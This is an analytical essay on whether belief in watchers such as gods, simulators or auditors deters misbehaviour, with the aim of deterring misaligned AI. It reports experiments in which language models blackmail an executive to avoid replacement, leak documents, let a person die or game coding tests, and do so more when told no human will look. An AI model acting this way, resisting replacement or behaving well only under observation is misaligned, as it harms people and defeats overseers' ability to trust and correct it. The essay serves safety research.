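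People with psychopathy offer the best natural test of whether belief in a watching god restrains people through fear. Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes a lack of guilt and empathy, impulsiveness and, in many accounts, unusually weak fear. If the belief keeps even people with these traits honest, the restraint can't depend much on fear, and it is easier to imagine the same restraint working on an AI.

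A proper test would measure three things in the same people, namely how far they believe in a watchful, punishing god (*B*), how psychopathic they are (*P*) and how much they cheat when alone. Researchers would then fit

$$\text{cheating} = a + bB + cP + d(B \times P)$$

For a person with psychopathy score *P*, the effect of belief is *b* + *dP*. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and full belief prevents four cheats out of twenty in someone with no psychopathic traits, so that *b* is −4. If *d* is zero, full belief also prevents four cheats in the most psychopathic person, but if *d* is 4, it prevents none. Knowing whether psychopathic people are religious, or whether religious people cheat less on average, isn't enough to work out *d*.

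In the first version of his "Simulation Theology", in February 2026, Habdank argued that belief in constant monitoring and inevitable consequences reduces antisocial behaviour in psychopathic people, and that a suitable belief might do the same for AIs. One source he cited, Shariff and Norenzayan's 2007 dictator-game paper, did not test psychopathy, and its main result has not held up.

Another was a 2025 study in *Personality and Individual Differences*. Earthpages' *Psychopathy and Spirituality* (2025) reports that it covered 137 incarcerated adults, 90 of them women, and found a strong negative correlation between psychopathic traits and religiosity or spirituality. The correlation was strongest for the emotional side of psychopathy, meaning a lack of empathy, guilt or remorse. It wasn't statistically significant among women alone. The study compared traits with beliefs, so it can't show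 that religion restrained anybody. If anything, it is discouraging for Habdank's purpose, because it suggests that the people most like the AI he has in mind are the least likely to take up the belief.

Research outside prisons leaves the same gap. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a large community survey, found that non-believers scored higher than believers on self-centred impulsivity and coldheartedness, though only the difference in coldheartedness was large enough to count as a small effect. It did not report a difference in the part of psychopathy closest to fearlessness. *Why Do You Believe in God?* found that people with more moral concern for others were more likely to believe in God, and it treats a lack of that concern as the main feature of psychopathy. These results are about coldness towards other people and don't measure fear of hell.

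Some strongly religious people have callous traits, so belief doesn't require warmth toward others. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Individuals that Identify as Religious and Have Dark Traits May Not Apply* (2025) reports on a study that sorted people into five groups by their religiousness, their spiritual struggles and the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and manipulativeness. One group, the "antisocial religious", scored high on both religiousness and dark traits. The group's existence gives little reason to think that belief had reformed its members.

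Two other studies come closer to measuring restraint. *Protective and risk factors of antisocial behaviors* surveyed 401 Brazilian students and found less antisocial behaviour among the more religious, although self-control, aggression and personal values predicted behaviour better. Its analysis tested whether dark traits lead to bad behaviour partly through factors such as low self-control and low religiosity, not whether religion works equally well on people with and without those traits. Saladino, Mosca and colleagues (2024), in *Family religiosity and climate*, compared 102 religious and 112 non-religious boys in Italian youth detention and described personal, internalised religiosity as protective against deviance. However, boys in detention aren't necessarily psychopathic, and the study relied on their own questionnaire answers.

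None of this gives a value for *d*. Belief could easily turn out to restrain some psychopathic people, and that would be a valuable result. A finding that it restrains none of them would be harder to interpret, because psychopathic people are often impulsive as well as unafraid, and someone who rarely thinks about next week may ignore hell for that reason alone. A patient AI that felt no fear would not have that reason to ignore a distant punishment.

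### Simulation Theology

Habdank uses the human evidence to support his proposal to give an AI a whole worldview, Simulation Theology, which he models on robotics. Engineers often train one neural network on the pooled experience of thousands of virtual robots in a simulated environment, then install it in a real robot. In Simulation Theology, humans take the place of the virtual robots. A being outside our universe, the Higher-Level Optimizer, runs the universe to train a "master network" of human intelligence, and each human life is a trial run that improves the network.

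The AI contributes nothing to that network. If it kills off humanity, the simulation stops producing what the optimizer wants, so the optimizer shuts it down, AI included, and uses the computing power for something else. Enslaving people or keeping them all in identical comfort would be no better, because the training needs varied lives that people choose for themselves. The optimizer sees everything and can step in before the end by nudging probabilities or breaking the laws of physics.

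Habdank gives a condition for when this deters an AI. Let *p* be the AI's credence in the worldview, *t* the chance that a harmful plan would make the optimizer intervene or end the run, *L* the value the AI places on the run continuing, and *B* what it would gain from the plan. The plan isn't worth it if

$$p \, t \, L > B$$

If *p* is 5% and *t* is 50%, an AI that would gain one planet's worth of resources must value the run's continuation at more than 40 planets.

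This calculation doesn't require fear, but *L* might be small for the AI that worries people most. Habdank expects almost any goal-directed AI to want to survive, because it can't pursue its goals otherwise. An AI that wants to survive for this reason values survival only for what it could achieve by surviving, which is very little for Bostrom's paperclip maximizer in a simulation.

The argument also doesn't account for observers who want something else. Habdank acknowledges that he made humanity the purpose of the simulation because this serves alignment, and that robotics doesn't imply it. In his analogy, a neural network is being trained, so an AI might reasonably conclude that it is the trainee and that humans are part of the training environment.

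Habdank accepts that the optimizer has tolerated a great deal of harm in human history. He argues that the AI will still stay well clear of the limit because it can't see where the limit is. A cautious person might do that, but an AI that calculates would estimate *t* from what it knows, including the fact that the Black Death didn't end the run, and act on the estimate. The estimate might still be high, because extinction is different enough from a plague.

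Habdank conceded in the February version that human belief frameworks cannot simply be transferred to machines, so he replaced heaven and hell with training runs, which he thinks a computer-based mind would find more natural. The new vocabulary might make the story more plausible to an AI, but it doesn't supply whatever made the original work in people. If that was fear or a childhood among believers, a story about robots would still lack it.

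Habdank has since revised the paper. The new version, which cites pages he consulted in October 2026, starts from experiments in which language models behaved better when they thought someone was testing them, and its references include no research on psychopathy or religion. The experiments are a sounder basis because they involve AIs. He also warns that the most misaligned systems may be the least receptive to the worldview, which fits the prison study rather well. He now relies less on fear, arguing that an AI restrained only by fear of termination stays restrained only while it believes the threat. He wants the AI to share the purpose of protecting human flourishing, with the observer as a backstop.

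He also wants developers to tell the AI that the worldview was constructed and that its central premise is an open question. This is more honest than presenting the worldview as fact, but it probably lowers *p* and so weakens the deterrent.

The tests Habdank proposes are better than the argument. They would compare nine versions of one model, one left unchanged and eight given equal amounts of training on different material. That material includes the full worldview, an all-seeing observer who imposes no consequences, a threat of shutdown without an all-seeing observer, the worldview's rules without the story behind them, and an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to safety. If the rules alone worked as well as the full worldview, developers should use the rules alone. Comparing the observer with the threat would be useful in itself, because studies of believers have had trouble separating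 the effect of a god's watching from the effect of its punishing. Habdank also proposes raising and lowering a model's credence in the worldview to see whether its conduct changes accordingly, as it should if the restraint comes from a calm expectation of consequences.

The work would have four phases. Researchers would first put each version's material in the instructions that an existing model reads before a conversation, then fine-tune models on it, then look for the ideas in the models' internal activity, and finally include the material in models' original training. Habdank reports no results from any phase and says that no one has yet trained the worldview into a model. The first phase needs only some text and an existing model, so it is a little surprising that the revised paper, eight months later, doesn't include results from it.

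### Emotion-like states in language models

The comparison with psychopaths assumes that an AI has no fear. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with interpretability methods, which are used to find patterns in a network's internal activity that represent particular ideas. They found patterns for 171 emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. These patterns respond to the emotional tone of a conversation and causally influence what the model writes.

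In its summary of its paper *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic suggests that training pushes models to act like a character with human characteristics, so they may develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. If that is right, a model could have picked up something that works like the fear of God from the same sermons and confessions that taught it what that fear is.

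The researchers don't claim that Claude feels anything, and whether it does may not matter for predicting its behaviour. A state could make a model back away from a forbidden act when the model thought someone was watching, whether or not that state was painful.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the patterns don't do much of what emotions do in animals. It notes that human emotions have variable signatures in the brain, unlike the consistent and separate patterns in Claude. More importantly, it finds that the patterns change the model's output but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way an emotion would. A frightened person can't easily think about anything except the threat. If a model's fear affects only its next few sentences, the model might write nervously about the simulators and still carry on dismantling the Earth.

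The pattern might also represent someone else's fear. A model writing a ghost story presumably needs to represent the fear of the person in the haunted house, but this doesn't make the model afraid of ghosts.

What an AI fears would matter at least as much as whether it can feel fear, because even a fear that affected its plans could lead it to do harm. Fear of God restrains believers who think obedience will keep them safe. An AI that feared shutdown more than it feared any simulator might attack the people able to shut it down. Habdank cites tests in which models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced.

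It is too early to say that AIs lack fear, and the evidence doesn't show that they have a kind that would protect people. But researchers could test whether a model's restraint depends on fear, which they have not managed to do in people. They could tell the model that a hidden observer might punish it, check whether its fear pattern becomes more active, and then suppress that pattern while leaving the information about the observer in place. If the model went back to misbehaving, its restraint had depended on something like fear. If it still held back, the expectation of punishment was enough. Restraint that depended on the fear pattern would be fragile in a more capable AI, which might learn to suppress that pattern on its own.

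## How far people act on the punishments they believe in

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a god will punish her for being unfair, and that the punishment would be about as bad as losing $100,000. She is dividing some money in private and could keep an extra $5 that ought to go to someone else. Her expected loss from keeping it is 10% of $100,000, or $10,000, so she should give it up. Keeping the $5 would be worth it only if she put the chance of punishment below 1 in 20,000. Most descriptions of hell sound much worse than losing $100,000, which would make that threshold even lower.

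Real believers respond far less than this, and the consequences they expect seem to have only a weak effect on what they do. In the coin games, which used thirty coins, players with the strongest belief in a watchful, punishing god left a distant stranger less than two coins more than players with the weakest belief did. In Shariff and Norenzayan's first cheating test, students who believed in God cheated as much as students who didn't.

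One way to express it is as a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the share of the expected punishment that actually enters a person's decision. If *p* is her credence in the punishment and *L* is how bad it would be, she keeps the money when

$$w \, p \, L < \$5$$

With *p* at 10% and *L* at $100,000, her *w* would have to be below 0.0005. An optimizer has a *w* of 1. A trained AI might fall in between, and even a mild version of the human habit could change its decision. The AI that gave 15% credence to Matolcsi's simulators spared humans because an expected gain of 1.5 planets outweighed an expected loss of 0.85. With a *w* of one half, it would count the gain as only 0.75 planets and take the Earth.

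Nobody can estimate *w* from the studies of believers, because researchers seldom ask people how likely they think a punishment is or how bad it would be. A woman who keeps the $5 may have a *w* of 1 but expect God not to punish her for it.

### What religious people report and what they do

A 2024 meta-analysis by Kelly, Kramer and Shariff, covering 237 samples and 811,663 people, found that more religious people were somewhat kinder, with a correlation of 0.13. The correlation was 0.15 when people reported on their own behaviour but only 0.06 when researchers measured the behaviour directly. With a correlation of 0.06, about 52% of the more religious half of people would also be in the kinder half, compared with 50% if there were no link. The link differed at most slightly between helping and refraining from harm, so there is little reason to think the figure would be much higher for conduct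 that resembles sparing humanity.

The three researchers discuss several explanations for the gap. Religious people may exaggerate their own kindness, or people who like to present themselves well may claim to be both kind and devout. Alternatively, laboratory tests may miss much of the kindness that religious people show. This last explanation has some merit, because one decision in one game is a noisy measure of character. If only 30% of the variation in a game reflected lasting differences between people, a true correlation of 0.11 would show up as 0.06. Correcting for that noise would close about half of the gap, but the correlation would still be small.

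Results from the dictator game are a little higher. *Divine Prosociality* (Ruberto, 2024) combined 39 experiments and found that the religious groups gave away 33% of their money and the others 29%. That comparison is hard to interpret because the "religious" group in 19 of the experiments was people who had just received a religious reminder. In the other 20, which classified people by their stated faith or attendance, religious people gave about 0.25 standard deviations more, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.46 standard deviations, and results varied widely between experiments.

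The link between belief and behaviour is also weak outside religion. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, cite a synthesis of meta-analyses that put the average correlation between the two at 0.17 overall, 0.11 for health and 0.07 for the environment. In *SSSR presidential address rain dances in the dry season*, the sociologist Mark Chaves (2010) argued that decades of research had found that people's religious ideas and behaviour are rarely consistent, although much writing about religion assumes that they are.

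Some of the more encouraging results about punishment are also self-reports. *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality* describes an experiment by Yilmaz and Bahçekapili in which people who read Qur'an passages about divine punishment reported more helpful intentions than people who read passages about mercy. It also describes a study in Burkina Faso that measured conduct in a trust game. People reminded of traditional beliefs and supernatural punishment behaved more cooperatively than a control group. Measured conduct is much better evidence than reported intentions, for AIs as well as people.

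### Belief in hell and national crime rates

Crime statistics don't depend on what believers say about themselves. For *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, Azim Shariff and Mijke Rhemtulla combined surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries with United Nations figures for ten crimes, from homicide to car theft. They averaged the ten into one crime rate and predicted it from the share of people who believe in hell and the share who believe in heaven. With everything in standard deviations, the result was

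$$\text{crime} = -1.94 \times \text{hell} + 1.96 \times \text{heaven}$$

With belief in heaven held constant, one standard deviation more belief in hell was associated with almost two standard deviations less crime. If individuals responded to hell this strongly, weak consequentialism would hardly be a problem.

But coefficients this large are possible only because the two beliefs rise and fall together across countries. If *r* is the correlation between them, the equation accounts for a share of the variation in crime equal to

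$$1.94^2 + 1.96^2 - 2(1.94)(1.96)\,r$$

The share of variation in crime explained by the two beliefs can't exceed 1, so *r*, the correlation between the beliefs across countries, must be at least 0.87. Countries with similar levels of belief in heaven therefore rarely differ much in belief in hell. The same regression coefficients imply that belief in hell alone correlates with crime at −1.94 + 1.96*r*, which is between −0.24 and about zero. Countries with more believers in hell thus have at most slightly less crime. Crime is strongly related to the gap between the two beliefs, and is higher where many people believe in heaven but not in hell.

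Shariff and Rhemtulla found that the pattern held after they controlled for wealth, inequality, imprisonment, dominant religion, personality, church attendance and several other factors. Their model had 15 predictors for only 67 countries, and just 28 countries had figures for car theft. Income inequality had no significant effect on average crime in this model. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, lists eight cross-national studies that link inequality to homicide, so the lack of a significant effect here is a reason to be careful with the model.

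In *Belief in hell is associated with lower crime rates*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2012) questioned the crime figures because Sweden and Norway seemed to have more crime than the United States, and he complained that the processed data weren't available to check. One reader looked up the sources and found that Swedish police probably count every assault, while the American figures include only serious ones. Swedes also report about ten times as many bicycle thefts per person as Americans. Another reader suspected that the whole pattern came from Latin America, which has a lot of crime and many people who believe only in heaven, and from Asia, which has little crime and few believers in either heaven or hell.

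The study's data partly address both complaints. Before the extra controls were added, the pattern also held for homicide, which countries record more consistently than assault. It appeared within three of the four regions that had enough data, including Africa and a group of European and wealthy English-speaking countries. Shariff and Rhemtulla are right that treating religion as a single thing can hide opposite effects. Jensen had already found in *Religious cosmologies and homicide rates among nations* (2006) that some aspects of religiosity went with more homicide and others with less.

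If belief in hell does reduce crime, it may do so by making society more punitive, as both Gelman and the study suggest. A would-be thief in a society full of believers may then worry about his neighbours and the courts, whatever he thinks of the afterlife. A single AI that had taken over the world would have no neighbours or courts to worry about.

### Likely punishments and severe ones

Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the sentence. An AI that only maximized its expected money would give likelihood and severity equal weight. It would treat a 50% chance of a $200 fine the same as a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 fine, because both cost $100 on average, but many people would worry only about the first.

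In theory, a god who sees everything should enforce rules perfectly. *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* points out that human authorities miss crimes, misjudge them and may face retaliation for punishing them, while an all-knowing god has none of these problems. A believer with no doubts expects punishment to be both certain and severe. But for someone who thinks the god is only 10% likely to exist, the chance of being punished by it is at most 10%, even if it would see every crime.

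An AI that is unsure whether simulators exist would be like the doubter. If it had learned to respond to risks as people do, promising it more planets would help much less than persuading it that the simulators exist. This is a problem for anyone in Matolcsi's position, because they can easily promise a larger reward but mostly can't supply the evidence that would raise the AI's credence.

### Delay, forgiveness and inattention

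The woman with the $5 may discount a punishment that comes only after death. If she expects to live another 40 years, an expected loss of $10,000 is worth less than $5 today if she discounts the future at about 21% a year. That rate is high, but many people pay about as much interest on a credit card. So delay could explain a good deal of ordinary sin, at least for people who picture hell as finite.

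Discounting would explain much less about an AI. A paperclip maximizer that values each paperclip equally, no matter when it's made, doesn't discount the future. It may also expect to last for billions of years, so a punishment 40 years away would count almost in full.

Believers may also hope for forgiveness. That hope would justify keeping the $5 only if the woman thought there was less than one chance in 2,000 that her god, if he exists, would punish her for it. Someone who believes that God forgives everyone who asks, or that he doesn't care about $5, could well be that confident. Such hopes do seem to affect behaviour. In one of the experiments in which Christians wrote about God, those who wrote about a forgiving God overpaid themselves by nearly two dollars, compared with less than 50 cents for those who wrote about a punishing God or a human.

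If this explanation is right, believers weigh the consequences they expect better than they seem to, and researchers have misjudged what those expectations are. An AI would still need its own reasons to expect forgiveness. A god might overlook $5, but the AI could not count on its observer to overlook the killing of all humans, and nobody would be left for it to make amends to.

The effect of a reminder fades too quickly for delay or forgiveness to explain it. In the Marrakesh study, all the shopkeepers who decided while they could hear the call to prayer chose the most charitable option, but fewer than half of those who decided in the 20 minutes after it ended did. Their views about the afterlife can hardly have changed in that time.

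Granados Samayoa and Albarracín offer a theory of inattention that fits this. They propose that a belief influences behaviour only when a person infers an action from it, which people are more likely to do when making a decision than when just taking in information. They also expect long chains of inference to break more easily, especially when people are distracted. To get from "God exists" to leaving the $5, the woman has to think that God watches her, dislikes this sort of thing, and will punish her for it. If she starts from "keeping this money will bring punishment", she needs only one step.

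An optimizer would take its beliefs about simulators into account in every decision. A language model that works through problems in writing might have a clear view about simulators and never use it, because a task such as designing a solar collector gives it no obvious reason to think of them.

### Whether religious belief is ordinary belief

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks the puzzle about conduct arises because we use the word "belief" for two different attitudes, which he calls *factual belief* and *religious credence* (*Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, 2014). His "credence" has nothing to do with probability. A factual belief, such as that there is milk in the fridge, guides what a person does wherever it is relevant, supports her other reasoning, and disappears when she finds no milk there. A religious credence usually does none of these things. It is closer to make-believe,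 though people treat it with reverence and regard it as part of who they are.

One of his examples is a study of the Vezo of Madagascar, who were less likely to say that a dead ancestor could see or think when the question came up outside a ritual. If people believe their ancestors watch them only during rituals, that would help explain why the belief doesn't prevent much wrongdoing the rest of the time.

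Neil Levy, also a philosopher, disagrees. His *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* argues that other beliefs are sensitive to context too. A physicist who knows the equation for falling objects doesn't use it to catch a ball, because it is too hard to think with at that speed, and religious ideas may be hard to think with in the same way. Van Leeuwen's *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* replies that "God is watching", unlike an equation, is easy to understand in any setting. It cites considerable research suggesting that popular religious ideas spread because they come naturally to people. Van Leeuwen seems to be right on this point.

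Levy's later paper, *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, gives a better explanation by suggesting that some beliefs have too little content to act on. Most people who accept evolution know little more about it than that all life has a common ancestor, so they reason badly about it. The same may be true of a doctrine like the Trinity, but a person who believes that God punishes theft knows to avoid stealing.

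He also argues that many people don't believe what they tell researchers. In one survey, 104 people agreed that the Canadian military was secretly breeding an army of super-intelligent giant raccoons, and they also endorsed far more of the real conspiracy theories than other respondents did. In another survey, about 4% of Americans seemed to be ingesting cleaning products to ward off COVID-19, but the figure fell to zero when researchers removed people who had failed sincerity checks or answered by mistake. Few people would joke about hell this way, but where belief in hell is respectable, some people who don't believe in it will say they do. They would look like weak consequentialists without being believers.

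Eric Schwitzgebel, reviewing Van Leeuwen's later book *Religion as Make-Believe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests that people might instead hold ordinary factual beliefs with only moderate confidence. Someone who is 75% sure that prayer heals still has good reason to see a doctor as well. He also points out that Van Leeuwen has no systematic evidence about what share of religious people are make-believers and what share simply think their doctrines are true.

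Moderate confidence explains the visit to the doctor but not the $5. At 75% confidence, the woman's expected loss would be $75,000, and even at 10% it would be two thousand times what she stands to gain. Some combination of forgiveness, inattention and beliefs that people don't really hold seems a more likely explanation, and it probably differs from person to person. Levy grants in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) that the content of people's beliefs explains many such failures to act, but far from all.

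If Van Leeuwen is right about even some believers, something similar could be true of language models. A model might discuss the simulation hypothesis and give it 15% when a user asks, without that figure ever affecting its plans, because it learned to talk about simulators from conversations in which nothing depended on the answer. Its stated 15% would then be a poor guide to the *p* in the calculation about sparing humans. Van Leeuwen argues that people have this attitude because it marks them as members of a group, but an AI could develop a similar split between what it says and what it does without belonging to one.

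### People who think they may live in a simulation

People who give the simulation hypothesis a serious probability are the closest human match to an AI considering whether hidden observers are watching it. They usually reached that view through an argument, so upbringing, fear and religious identity mostly don't confound the comparison.

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number. He says it has clearly influenced his intellectual work. The effects on his personal life have been subtler, and he mentions a growing sense of humility about existence and some widening of his spiritual outlook. He advises people to brush their teeth, get enough sleep and be kind to people and animals, whether or not they are simulated.

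This is one man's report about himself, and nothing in it suggests that thinking about simulators has made him more honest or generous. The coin games, cheating tests and surveys of believers were about gods, not simulators, so there is no good evidence here that taking the simulation hypothesis seriously changes how anyone treats others.

However, Bostrom shouldn't be counted as a weak consequentialist, because he doesn't claim to know what simulators want, whereas believers usually know what their god wants. He thinks Hanson's suggestions for pleasing simulators may be sound, but are weak and partly outweighed by other considerations. If simulators are as likely to reward selfishness as kindness, even a person with a *w* of 1 should act no differently than before.

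But someone who strictly calculated expected value could ignore the two possibilities only if they balanced almost perfectly. Suppose she gives 11% credence to simulators who would impose a loss of $100,000 for unfairness and 9% to simulators who would impose the same loss for fairness. The difference of 2 percentage points gives unfairness an expected cost of $2,000, so she should give up the $5 she would gain by it. People tend to treat a rough balance like this as no reason to act differently. Bostrom seems to expect that a machine might not, since he says that simulations have no very radical implications for how we should live now but may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do.

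A fairly inexpensive study could separate these possibilities. Researchers could ask people how likely they think it is that they live in a simulation and what they think simulators would reward or punish, then give them a chance to cheat in private some weeks later. If people cheated as much as everyone else despite being fairly sure that simulators punish cheating, that would be much better evidence of weak consequentialism than any evidence about belief in hell, because few of them would be counting on forgiveness or repeating what their parents taught them.

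### Why an AI could respond more or less than people do

An optimizer might act fully on a credence that people ignore. Nobody has measured believers' *w*, but if some of them keep $5 despite an expected loss of $10,000, an AI with the same credence and a *w* of 1 would respond at least two thousand times as strongly. We can't infer this from a correlation of 0.06 between religiosity and kindness, because the correlation describes differences among people, not how any agent weighs a risk.

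The same AI might also disregard a credence that would trouble a believer. A person who thinks there is a 1% chance of hell can lie awake over it, and may return a lost wallet as a result. Under Matolcsi's offer, 1% is well below the break-even credence of about 9%, so an optimizer would take the Earth. The woman with the $5 risks 20,000 times what she could gain, and restraint looks easy in her case partly because honesty costs her so little. This AI has to give up a planet for a chance at ten.

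Human effect sizes therefore set no upper or lower limit on an AI's response. Researchers have found that belief in hell has small effects on people, but effects of any size would not show whether an AI would spare us.

Training could also push an AI in either direction. Developers have good reason to teach an AI to disregard small probabilities of enormous rewards and punishments, because otherwise any user could control it by inventing a powerful being who demands obedience. An AI that learned this well would probably dismiss the simulators too.

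## Experiments on language models told they are watched or tested

Experimenters can tell a language model that there is a 5% chance it is being watched and then see what it does, which nobody can do with a churchgoer and her god. They describe the observer in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before it starts work, and run the same scenario a hundred times. Then they change one sentence and run it again.

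Several of these experiments use a scenario that Anthropic published in 2025. A model handling email for a fictional company learns from the messages that an executive is about to replace it with another system and that he is having an affair. The scenario makes blackmail look like the model's only way to avoid being replaced. When Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 a goal that the company no longer shared, the model blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

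### Stating the odds of an audit

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (ICML 2026) comes closest to the calculation about simulators because its prompts included a probability. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1 were told that the chance of an audit was 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. As the stated chance rose, the rate of harmful acts fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, and the models wrote more about the odds in their reasoning.

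This is a much better test than hiding the word "prophet" in a puzzle, because the prompts mention an audit even when its probability is zero. The mention alone therefore can't explain the difference.

For hidden observers, the low end of the scale matters most. Few people expect an AI to be 95% sure that simulators exist, while 5% and 10% are on either side of the roughly 9% at which Matolcsi's offer breaks even. The falls of 18 to 49 points cover the whole range up to 95%, so they don't show how much of the change came at the low end. If the decline were even, a 10% chance of an audit would produce a drop of only about 5 points in the most responsive model and about 2 points in the least responsive. It would take thousands of runs to distinguish a 2-point drop from luck.

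If most of the fall in blackmail came instead between 0 and 5%, the models would be reacting to the bare possibility of an audit, and giving a modest probability to the existence of simulators might hold them back too. If most of it came above 50%, the models would be treating a one-in-ten chance of an audit much as people seem to treat a one-in-ten chance of a god. An optimizer with fixed stakes would show neither pattern, because it would blackmail every time below some probability of an audit and never above it.

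Some prompts in the study also named victims, adding that engineers would lose their jobs or that the company would deactivate other AI agents. The models generally acknowledged these consequences in their reasoning, but their rates of harm didn't change in any consistent way. This reflects badly on the models, but it is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that hidden observers will protect us. A misaligned AI may not care about its victims, and the models in this study showed some concern about getting caught even though they were indifferent to victims.

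### Saying that somebody is or isn't watching

A May 2026 comparison of 22 models from nine developers used definite statements about monitoring rather than odds. One version of the prompt said a compliance team would review the model's actions, and another said no human would ever see them. Other versions told the model not to endanger anyone, told it that any strategy was acceptable, or gave neither instruction. The scenarios gave models a chance to commit blackmail, leak confidential documents or let a trapped executive die. Each model was run 100 times on each version it received.

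| Model and harmful act | Told not to endanger anyone | Told of a compliance review | Told nothing | Told that no human will look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, blackmail | 9% | 71% | 91% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, blackmail | 73% | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, leaking | 12% | 65% | 54% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, blackmail | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

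GPT-4.1's blackmail rate was 24 percentage points lower with a reviewer than without one, a large effect by the standards of the research on believers. It still blackmailed the executive in 71% of the runs in which it had good reason to expect that someone would read the email. DeepSeek V3.2's rate hardly changed when there was a reviewer.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the exception. It leaked documents slightly more often with a reviewer than when the prompt mentioned no one, but that gap could easily be chance. Assuring it that no human would look had a clear effect, raising leaking from 54% to 87%. The model may have been acting as if someone might be checking until it was told that nobody was. An AI that had taken over the world would permanently have that assurance about humans. But DeepSeek V4 Pro blackmailed and let the executive die at nearly the same rates with and without a reviewer, so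 even this pattern is limited to one kind of harm.

The newest Claude and GPT models in the comparison behaved well throughout, including when they were told that no human would review their actions. This is encouraging evidence about those models, but it shows almost nothing about the effect of observers, because a misbehavior rate of zero can't fall. The blackmail scene had also been public for about a year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly identified it as a test, and a model that has spotted a test probably doesn't believe that its actions will go unreviewed.

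In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used duller and more realistic work, in the form of 20 small coding tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An honest agent therefore had to leave one test failing and report the problem. In half of the runs, they told the model in the prompt that a human auditor would review every change to every file. They preregistered their predictions and ran five models through 600 episodes.

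With the auditor, the odds of cheating were 0.60 times as high as without one (95% interval 0.35 to 1.02). The difference wasn't significant after Ozer and Nti corrected for testing several predictions at once, so their registered result is no reliable effect. Models differed widely. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of episodes without the auditor and 75% with one. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 67% to 63% and Qwen3.7-Plus from 68% to 70%, while two Claude models never cheated in 240 episodes. Ozer and Nti later added two more models. Kimi K3 responded more strongly than any other model, cheating in 57 of 60 episodes without the auditor and 26 of 60 with one, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every episode.

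Two of the seven models seem to have responded to the auditor, and nobody could have identified them by asking the models. In an earlier part of the study, models faced dilemmas about taking shortcuts while imagining that they had human impulses. DeepSeek and Qwen gave the risk of getting caught or harming their own standing as the main reason for 17 and 36 of their refusals, respectively. GPT-5.6 refused all 100 times, giving moral reasons in 88 cases and fear of detection in none. Yet GPT-5.6 was the one that cheated less in front of an auditor, while DeepSeek and Qwen did not respond to him. Religious people's accounts of their own kindness are also a poor guide to their behaviour, but the gap between account and behaviour is far wider in these models.

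### A watcher or an instruction?

Telling a model that it is monitored may change its behavior without making it expect consequences. A new employee who hears that the compliance team will read her emails learns both that someone is watching and that the company cares about compliance. A model could be responding entirely to the second kind of information.

Ozer and Nti accidentally found good evidence that models respond to hints like this. They gave seven models a questionnaire that measures impatience by offering a choice between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. A sentence saying that the model was under pressure raised measured impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when it followed a first round of answers. Ozer and Nti concluded that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

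In another condition, the coding agents received one added sentence explaining that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. No agent cheated in any of the 280 episodes, even Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had previously cheated 120 times out of 120. The auditor had never come close to eliminating cheating. He may have been ineffective partly because nobody had told the agents whether he wanted them to follow the specification or pass all five tests.

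The comparison of 22 models supports the same conclusion. An instruction not to endanger anyone cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate to 9%, while mentioning a compliance team cut it only to 71%. The write-up interprets this gap as evidence that the two work through partly different mechanisms. That may be right, but a vague hint would also have less effect than a plain order if both worked through the same mechanism.

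An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by telling the model that an auditor will reward successful blackmail. The model should then blackmail more often if it is responding to expected consequences, and less often if any mention of an auditor prompts it to behave well.

### When the model itself suspects a test

For its 2025 report, Anthropic also added a notice to the blackmail scene telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should work out which before acting. Over 500 runs, the model judged the scene to be a test 64.8% of the time and real 21.4% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of the runs it called a test.

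That finding made many people think of evaluation awareness as a restraint. But it has the same weakness as a comparison of believers with non-believers, because the model's own reasoning determined which group each run fell into. Whatever led the model to conclude "this is a test" may also have led it to think harder about blackmail. Anthropic's own researchers warned that what a model writes may not reflect what drives its choice. The question can also make a model suspect a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added a similar question to a different scene and found signs that models took the question itself as a clue that they were in a test.

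In the ICML study, models were told outright that they were in a behavioural evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 then behaved about as well as it did under a very likely audit, and R1 improved somewhat. Claude Opus 4, the model in Anthropic's experiment, barely changed. Opus 4 may not have believed the notice. But if its blackmail rate had fallen to 6.5% because it believed it was being tested, one would expect telling it so to have had a larger effect.

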